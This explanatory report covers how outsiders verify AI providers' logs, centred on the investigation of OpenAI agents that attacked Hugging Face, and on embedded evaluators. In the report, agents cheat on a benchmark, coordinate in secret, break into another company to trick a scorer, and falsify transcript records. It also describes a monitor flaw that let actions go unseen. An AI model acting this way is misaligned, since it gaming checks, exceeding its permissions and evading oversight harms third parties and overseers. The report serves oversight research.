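### Reading rooms and searches by the provider

In a reading room, the verifier examines the data on the provider's premises and can't take copies away. OpenAI proposed one in September 2024 for its training data, the text its models learn from. It offered laptops in a single room in San Francisco, a setting the court described as very tightly controlled. The law firms for the Times and the Daily News had no offices in the city, so lawyers and experts flew across the country.

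The News Plaintiffs said the room worked badly. They counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. In November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines set aside for the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs then spent three more months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run itself. This is one side's account, but it shows how much outside inspectors depend on the company they are inspecting. An auditor should at least be able to bring its own software, keep encrypted copies of its results and get a log of every interruption.

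A verifier can also miss evidence it already has access to. The plaintiffs spent months demanding a set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had stripped of identifying details. In May 2026 OpenAI replied that the set had been available for inspection with the training data since April 2025. The plaintiffs suspect that OpenAI either hid the set among the training data or hadn't realised it was there. A signed list of the files, with a description and a hash for each, would have avoided the confusion.

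If the provider runs the searches instead, the verifier sees fewer private conversations but has to trust the provider's account of its own systems. In May 2025 an OpenAI engineer declared that the company had no mechanism to search a large set of logs for specific content and would have to build one. The plaintiffs say he contradicted this when they questioned him again in April 2026, and that OpenAI had been running such searches since before the lawsuit. OpenAI denies misrepresenting its ability to search, according to Moreno.

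A verifier can test a provider's log searches with conversations whose contents it already knows. If the verifier has had 20 conversations containing a certain phrase and the provider's search finds only 14, the search is missing many relevant records. But every search term still reveals to the provider what the verifier suspects. The plaintiffs raised a similar objection to OpenAI's proposal, based on the rule that protects lawyers' preparations for a case.

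Searches and reading rooms can also be expensive. The Los Angeles Times reports that The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on litigation with AI companies. That sum covers far more than access to logs, but few independent researchers could afford even a small part of it.

### Running the auditor's program on attested hardware

An auditor can also send a program to the data and receive only the results. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. For a safety log, this could work as follows:

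1. The auditor writes a program to examine the records, and the provider checks that it will output only the agreed results.
2. The hardware loads the program and signs its hash together with a fresh random number from the auditor, so that the provider can't reuse an old signature.
3. The holders of the opening keys release them only to that program.
4. The program checks the records against the published Merkle root, examines them and signs the results.

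*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to safety benchmarks, the standard tests of how a model behaves. An outsider can confirm which model was run on which benchmark and that nobody changed the results, while the model stays secret. A log audit could protect the auditor's methods in the same way. If the provider never saw the auditor's test for wrongful refusals, it couldn't adjust its labels to pass. But the provider couldn't then inspect the whole program, so both sides would need a strict limit on what the program could output.

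*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses a similar conflict at a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. If the agency published its scoring rules, applicants would write for the model, but rejected applicants must be able to challenge the result. In the paper's design, the hardware signs a bundle for each application. The bundle includes hashes of the original file, of a cleaned version without hidden text, and of everything the model received. It also records the model and rules used, the time, and the model's assessment. An appeal board can then confirm that the agency used the approved model and rules on the right application. An AI provider could produce the same kind of bundle for a refusal, replacing the application with the user's prompt and the scoring rules with the provider's content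 policy.

The bundle would show that the system applied the required policy, but not that the policy was sensible or the refusal correct. The auditor's program could run a second classifier on the refused prompts, but classifiers make mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 refusals were wrong and that the classifier was right about 95 per cent of both the wrongful and the correct refusals. It would flag 950 wrongful refusals and 4,950 correct ones, so about 84 per cent of its flags would be false. Somebody would still have to read a sample of the flagged prompts.

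Even totals can reveal what one person did. An auditor might learn on Monday that a firm's staff made 15 refused requests about abortion. If one employee then closes their account and Tuesday's total for the remaining staff is 12, the auditor knows that this employee made three. The same can happen with searches that the provider runs. Bicakci suggests protecting published totals with differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide any one person's effect on the result. An error of about ten either way hardly matters in a count of 600,000 refusals, but it makes a count of three serious incidents useless.

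The verifier must trust the chip's maker, the chip's built-in software and the service that checks its signatures. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges the dependence on hardware makers and cites BadRAM, a practical attack that tricks such hardware by making two memory addresses point to the same place. Bicakci recommends using chips from more than one maker for important decisions. An independent body should keep the list of approved programs, because an agency that kept its own list would be deciding what counts as correct. Bicakci expects slower processing and delays at start-up but has no measurements, and advises each user to test the system before assuming the delay is negligible.

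### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a provider still has the opening key to an old log, but shouldn't receive the key. Let the key be 7, and replace every result by its remainder after division by 23. The provider published 2⁷ when it created the key. Since 2⁷ is 128, the published number is 13. The proof then takes three messages:

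1. The provider picks a random number, here 4, and sends 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The auditor sends back a random challenge, here 3.
3. The provider multiplies the key by the challenge and adds its random number, which gives 7 × 3 + 4 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so it subtracts 22 and sends 3.

The auditor checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. The first is 8. For the second, 13³ leaves 12, and 16 × 12 = 192, which also leaves 8. A provider that had lost the key could prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, so it would usually fail. Yet the auditor learns nothing about the key, because the auditor could have made up the same three messages by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then calculating the 16 from them. The proof is convincing only because the provider had to send 16 before it knew the challenge.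 Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, since anyone could find a key as small as 7 by trying every possible key.

Longer proofs can cover statements such as "every attempt in this log has exactly one outcome" or "the approved classifier gave this hidden prompt a score above 0.9". The second would let a user confirm that the provider had applied its stated policy without learning how the classifier works. It wouldn't show that the policy was right, and the auditor would still need evidence that the hidden prompt was the one the user sent.

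The main obstacle is the computing power required, because the proof has to cover each step of the computation. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) performs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word it processes. Bicakci considers zero-knowledge proofs too computationally demanding for models of this size and expects them to become an alternative only in the medium to long term. Computing directly on encrypted data is also too slow, by several orders of magnitude. Providers could start with proofs about counts and keys, which need far less computation, and with proofs about safeguard classifiers, many of which are much smaller than the models they protect.

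## What investigators could verify in OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study its agents' raw transcripts on its premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain at length what they could check and what they had to take on trust. Their investigation is therefore a rare practical test of what outsiders can learn from a provider's logs.

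### The attack

In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted route and began looking for ways to cheat. One agent set up a message board in OpenAI's internal software store, and about 1,200 agents found it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, mostly on 11 July. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

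The transcripts changed the account of why the agents broke in. In July, OpenAI reported that they did it to steal the test's answers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it. Hugging Face's records could show what the agents did on its servers, but the evidence of their motives was in OpenAI's transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning.

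### Six days on site

The investigators worked at OpenAI from the evening of 29 July to 31 July, on 5 and 6 August, and on 15 and 16 August. The original plan covered only the first visit. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They could request data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

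The investigators also couldn't run HPIM. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it kept the investigators from testing whether HPIM would do the same or worse in a similar situation.

The agreement limited them to seven questions:

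- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed, a question that OpenAI added

The agreement excluded questions about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated. The review period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The formal period included the alert of 27 June, after which on-call staff let an evaluation continue, but the investigators had no mandate to judge whether that was the right decision.

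### How the choice of transcripts changed the findings

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day of the first visit, a full copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files. After reassembly, the board contained about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

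OpenAI said it picked these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses, the flaws the agents exploited or the message board itself. A later search for the board's name alone found more than four times as many transcripts, so the first set had left out most of the agents that used the board.

On their second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the attack on Hugging Face the transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found 15 about the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They matched three of the messages, and OpenAI matched six after a more thorough search. Because the sample was so small, six out of 15 could mean that the transcripts covered anywhere from 16 to 68 per cent of the attack. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly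 about the attack, and traced 25 per cent of them to agents in the transcripts, which narrows the range to 20 to 30 per cent. After allowing for missed matches, OpenAI estimated the coverage at roughly 30 per cent.

The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August. They had also offered to publish using the data they already had, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer because assembling the full data would have taken much longer. After the investigators warned in their next draft that the transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI collected a larger set and invited them back. The order of events suggests that their freedom to publish this warning gave them some leverage.

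On the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, selected by taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's name. Of these, 1,074 came from HPIM agents and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Some were also in the earlier set, so the investigators received about 1,300 different transcripts in total. An outsider can tell what this selection method would include and what it would miss, which wasn't clear from OpenAI's description of the first search.

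The larger set changed what the investigators found as well as how sure they were. After the second visit, they still didn't know how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With the larger set, they could identify the writers and readers of most messages and follow an assignment from one agent to the next. The recurring label "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some project, turned out to be part of the name of an agent that had given others hundreds of assignments. They also discovered on this visit that agents had falsified some of the records in the transcripts.

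### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

The investigators then repeated the completeness test on the larger set, again using the message board as their outside list of events. They randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July. For each message, an AI agent searched all the transcripts for the action that had posted it, and tried other methods if the first failed.

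| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a restart had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably posted the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

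These figures add up to 101. In their text, Wijk and colleagues count six messages with a known agent but no known action, which would make the total 100. A script posted one message hours after its author's transcript ended. That message fits two rows, so the table may count it twice.

The investigators identified an agent for 99 of the 100 messages, so they believe the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. They found the action itself for only 93, so they believe they had a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. This estimate is lower because the set can include an agent but lack its last few hours of activity. A separate calculation of the loss from restarts gave 3 to 4 per cent, after first giving 7.5 per cent. The investigators considered the earlier figure too high, but readers can't assess their reasons because OpenAI redacted them to protect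 its intellectual property.

With a sample of 100 messages, the 95 per cent confidence range runs from 94.6 to almost 100 per cent for the first estimate, and from 86 to 97 per cent for the second. The sample therefore supports a figure of about 95 per cent or more for the agents, but it can't by itself establish "well over 95%". Even if the investigators had identified agents for all 100 messages, the true figure could have been as low as about 97 per cent, by the rule of thumb for random samples. If they had identified agents for 990 of 1,000 messages, the range would have been 98.2 to 99.5 per cent. OpenAI's earlier check began with 2,000 messages, so a larger sample was probably feasible.

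The sample also consists of messages rather than agents, so it mostly tests whether the busiest agents are present. An agent that posted ten of the 63,000 messages had less than a 2 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. If fifty such agents were missing, the estimates would hardly change.

The test also can't detect messages that agents sent elsewhere, through other parts of the software store or through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the store. The investigators' evidence was consistent with this, but they didn't examine it carefully.

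The board might also have been incomplete. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by the 19th agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it, so they could probably have deleted or edited messages. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and every attempt the investigators saw had failed. But the investigators had no transcripts from the days when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, because those days lay outside the agreed period. The date limit thus also weakened their check on evidence from within that period.

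### What rested on OpenAI's word

The investigators depended on OpenAI for much of the evidence and could test only some of it:

| What OpenAI supplied or stated | What the investigators could check |
|---|---|
| The transcripts were unredacted | They noticed no sign of redaction |
| The 1,196 transcripts came from the agreed search | The test with 100 messages, within its margin of error |
| The main board held at least 95% of messages sent through the software store | Scans of the transcripts agreed, but they made no careful test |
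| A model first gained administrator access to the store on 26 June | Nothing, because this was out of scope |
| The last significant attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July | Hugging Face reported cutting off access that day, and the transcripts agreed |
| HPIM was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release | They couldn't examine whether it had helped to train other models |

Outsiders can reduce this dependence, as the investigators did when they estimated the times of the agents' actions. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for points where a transcript showed the time, for instance because an agent had asked its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid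 one known time and predicted it from the known times around it. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the predictions were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. They then picked 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times, which were within a few minutes of their estimates.

The investigators had no comparable test for redaction. A Merkle root sent to an outsider in mid-July would have let them detect at least those changes made after that date.

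Readers must rely on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* for everything outside the agreed period. The report covers the whole episode, which lasted about two months, and OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings. The outside investigators didn't see the report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. Readers can't check much of the agents' reasoning themselves either, because the report quotes almost none of it, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*.

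### Genuine transcripts with false entries

More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool-call records that the agents had falsified. These records would have passed every check in an evidence pack, because the log accurately preserved what the logging system had received. Most designs for checkable logs guard against a dishonest provider, but here the false data came from the agents whose conduct the log was meant to record.

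All the falsified records the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The count of 96 transcripts is probably too low, since the search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. The investigators can't rule out subtler falsification, but they argue that agents would have had to progress from crude tests to perfect concealment, and that some intermediate attempts would probably have shown up. They saw no agent succeed in changing earlier entries in its transcript by 13 July.

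Investigators need an outside record to catch a false entry, and Hugging Face has one for part of the attack. The Decoder reports that its forensic analysis identified about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Investigators could look up each action in OpenAI's transcripts, and any that appeared only in Hugging Face's records would point to a false or missing entry. The comparison wouldn't cover anything the agents did without contacting Hugging Face.

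### An OpenAI model did most of the reading

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens (words or parts of words). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

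These analysis agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could, but they had no time to read much of the analysis for some of the searches. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed the omission for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote after the investigation that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

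The analysis agents also tended to accept the attackers' view of events. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous".

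GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and reading the transcripts might have made it more likely to side with the agents in them. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed any.

These weaknesses matter most when the investigators report that something didn't happen. A person can read the relevant passage to confirm that an agent joined the attack. But Wijk and colleagues also report that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and that at most six considered alerting a human and none tried to. These findings hold only if the model didn't overlook or suppress other examples. Future investigators could plant known examples among the transcripts and count how many the model finds. They could also have another company's model repeat some of the searches. The provider would have to agree, but an openly available model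 could run on the provider's own machines, so the transcripts would stay there.

The AI analysis had faults, but the investigators believe a similar study would have been "completely infeasible" without it in the time they had.

### Redactions, critics and METR's defence

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that wasn't already public. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. It also removed details of how it had trained and used HPIM. OpenAI commented on four drafts between 2 and 24 August. The investigators made corrections in response, and also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

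To limit the effect of these redactions, the investigators state at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They could not have honestly said this if OpenAI had cut a major finding and refused to let them mention the cut. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo Research later obtained a more explicit protection, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

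Critics thought the terms were too restrictive. The Indian Express wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms" and that the report might not tell the full story because it focused on a single week. Mother Jones pointed to the short visits and the heavy use of unreliable AI agents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers into its offices.

METR's own proposal for such investigations gives a fairer standard than perfection. In July 2026 it urged AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies. The Decoder lists the access it wanted, which goes well beyond what OpenAI gave:

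| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to see whether the behaviour recurs | GPT-5.6 Sol but not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
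| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR also suggested removing parts of a model's training data to see how its behaviour changes, which the investigators could not do at OpenAI. However, METR's proposal allows for narrower first investigations that establish the basic facts quickly. The work at OpenAI fits that description, and its title includes the word "brief".

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement partly because they think OpenAI set an excellent precedent by answering their questions openly, supplying more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice inviting them back. They also worried that a harsher report might discourage other companies from giving outsiders access. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

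The concern is reasonable because, as Platformer noted, nothing obliged OpenAI to give outsiders access. But readers can't tell which passages the investigators softened, or by how much. The same pressure applies to METR's current investigation of Anthropic's incidents, reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, because an investigator that works only by invitation always has a reason to be lenient with the company that invited it.

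## The access auditors and embedded evaluators need

To vouch for a whole log, an auditor has to examine the system that writes it, decide which records to open, question the staff who run the system and publish any discrepancies. An auditor can read many genuine transcripts and still be unable to vouch for the log they came from. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were in this position until OpenAI agreed to widen its search.

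### What an auditor has to examine

A system diagram shows each route by which a request or an agent's action reaches a model, and each point where the provider writes a record. If agents used by the provider's staff bypass the logger, the log won't include them, but an auditor who has the diagram can ask where their records are. Diagrams go out of date, so the auditor should also read the logging code.

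In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. The monitor's alerts would not have revealed the flaw, because unmonitored actions produce no alerts. OpenAI says it has since patched its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. Auditors therefore also need the right to return and test fixes.

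Retention settings determine how long the provider keeps each kind of record. The auditor needs the history of these settings as well as their current values. If a provider cut its retention period from two years to 90 days in March and restored it in June, the settings would look fine in November, but the records from before March would be gone.

Live queries let auditors search the log itself instead of an export that the provider has prepared. An auditor can give an agent a task at 10:00, look for the record at 10:05 and check whether it matches what the agent did. With an export, the auditor would have to wait for the provider to deliver the record, and couldn't tell whether anyone had corrected it in the meantime. Live queries also make it practical for auditors to draw random samples without telling the provider in advance which records they will check.

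Only staff can answer some questions, such as why a team ignored an alert or which system everyone knows to be unreliable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. When it later reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

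An auditor who wants to explain an agent's behaviour also needs training records. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model is not enough to assess scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer doesn't share. It wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of the model, transcripts from training, the tasks and rewards the developer used, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Staff decide how to respond, so evidence of those responses may be in incident records and internal messages instead of the model's transcripts.

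### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's four assessors

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a provider with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators. Anthropic announced its first in mid-September, Faculty, which is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. On 15 October it added METR and described three tiers of access, which Reuters reported in detail. OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments, with four assessors, on 16 November.

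| Assessor | Access | Payment | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | None, but free model access and tokens | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Anthropic has no veto |
| Second tier at Anthropic | More information than in the first tier | Not reported | As for METR | No approval needed |
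| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | A narrow review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Not reported | Part of the approval process | Anthropic must approve |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, at an early stage | Not reported | Not reported | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and pre-approved staff | Not reported | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports |
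| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | None, but free model access and tokens | OpenAI removes confidential information | After redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Not reported | OpenAI removes confidential information | After redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not reported | OpenAI removes confidential information | Findings as the work goes on, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

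Of these arrangements, METR's with Anthropic gives evaluators the most access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. But Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can therefore examine how Anthropic's own agents behave and how the company handles incidents, but it can't read customers' requests to check whether Claude was right to refuse them. To audit refusals, an evaluator would need another method, such as an approved program that reads the records on attested hardware and releases only totals.

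METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR will have both the transcripts and the monitoring records, so it can search the transcripts for misbehaviour that the monitors missed. It can also set its own priorities within the agreed access. The results will cover only that run. In a footnote reported by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for such assessments.

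Apollo will test four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

- Training did not reward models for subversion.
- Thorough tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about internal use is the hardest to verify from logs because it is a claim that something never happened. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempt, it could be 95 per cent confident that attempts occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 sessions. But if OpenAI's staff had run a million sessions, there could still have been nearly a thousand attempts. Apollo would need a search of the whole log, evidence that the search finds known examples, and confirmation that the log covers every internal agent.

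### The gap between OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

On 12 September Altman pledged "employee-like access" for outside evaluators. Von Arx told NPR that the November terms fall well short of that pledge. By her reading, only two of the four assessors can talk to employees, and none can read Slack, where staff message one another. An incident record may contain only the final decision, so evaluators may need those messages to see who disagreed and what they knew. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher who had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

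thezvi, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, gives a more mixed verdict. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked credible assessors and deserves credit for admitting them when nobody forced it to, but agrees that the terms don't meet the pledge. He also notices that OpenAI's announcement mentions the commitments it made at the White House but not Altman's promise.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that assessors get "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also told NPR that the industry has no standard for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It may do so, and four months inside the company is much longer than six days. Still, an employee investigating a problem can follow it from one system to the next and question whoever is responsible. OpenAI's assessors will often need permission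 for each step, so the company will know what they suspect before they have the evidence.

### Who controls the report

Even an auditor with full access can mislead the public if the provider controls the report. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two sources said that Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October.

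Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters the account doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

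Earlier practice was stricter than OpenAI's description. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to CNA, they also couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expect more openness in future.

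Suppose an auditor finds that 12 per cent of a provider's internal agent sessions left no log. A provider with a right of approval can stop the auditor from publishing the finding. If the provider can redact without notice, the report may omit the finding, and readers will take the log to be complete. If the auditor can disclose the redaction, readers at least know that something about the log's coverage is missing. METR's terms at Anthropic also let it argue publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted contents.

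METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with the same assurance as the report on the Hugging Face attack, that it mentions every redaction important to its conclusions. An auditor could also publish a hash of the unredacted report, so that a court or regulator that later obtained the full text could confirm it was the version the auditor had finished.

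An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models would be valuable to a rival, so the companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for access to public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR's precautions include approved devices and limits on which models' transcripts each researcher can view (METR, 2026).

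Readers may need information that a company regards as a trade secret to judge a risk. For instance, the way a provider trains its monitors may explain why they miss certain behaviour. A reasonable contract would let the provider remove the technical detail but not the auditor's conclusion about its effect. Banning evaluators from working at more than one company would prevent them from comparing one company's logging with another's.

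### Staff who talk to evaluators

Interviews help an auditor only if employees feel free to speak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why it dismissed them.

Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak said the company told him only that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real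 reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for looking at an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They also denied that OpenAI dismisses anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that OpenAI didn't make clear whether it had told the researchers what this further breach was.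 METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers can give only their own account. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, its remaining staff now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. The three researchers say their former colleagues are already afraid. A written rule on what employees may tell an auditor would protect both sides, because staff would know the limits and the company could point to a specific breach.

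OpenAI's agreement with Apollo sets rules for contact with employees, but they favour the company. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the logger was off for a weekend in May. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If Apollo can query the log, it can also look for the gap itself and publish what it finds without relying on the engineer. An assessor without live queries would have the engineer's claim but couldn't publish it.

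OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. In its October proposal, METR asks for private interviews instead, which would let employees report a problem without first identifying themselves to management.

### Standards for the depth of an audit

Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits of AI companies. The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust:

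- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. It also covers risks across the whole company.
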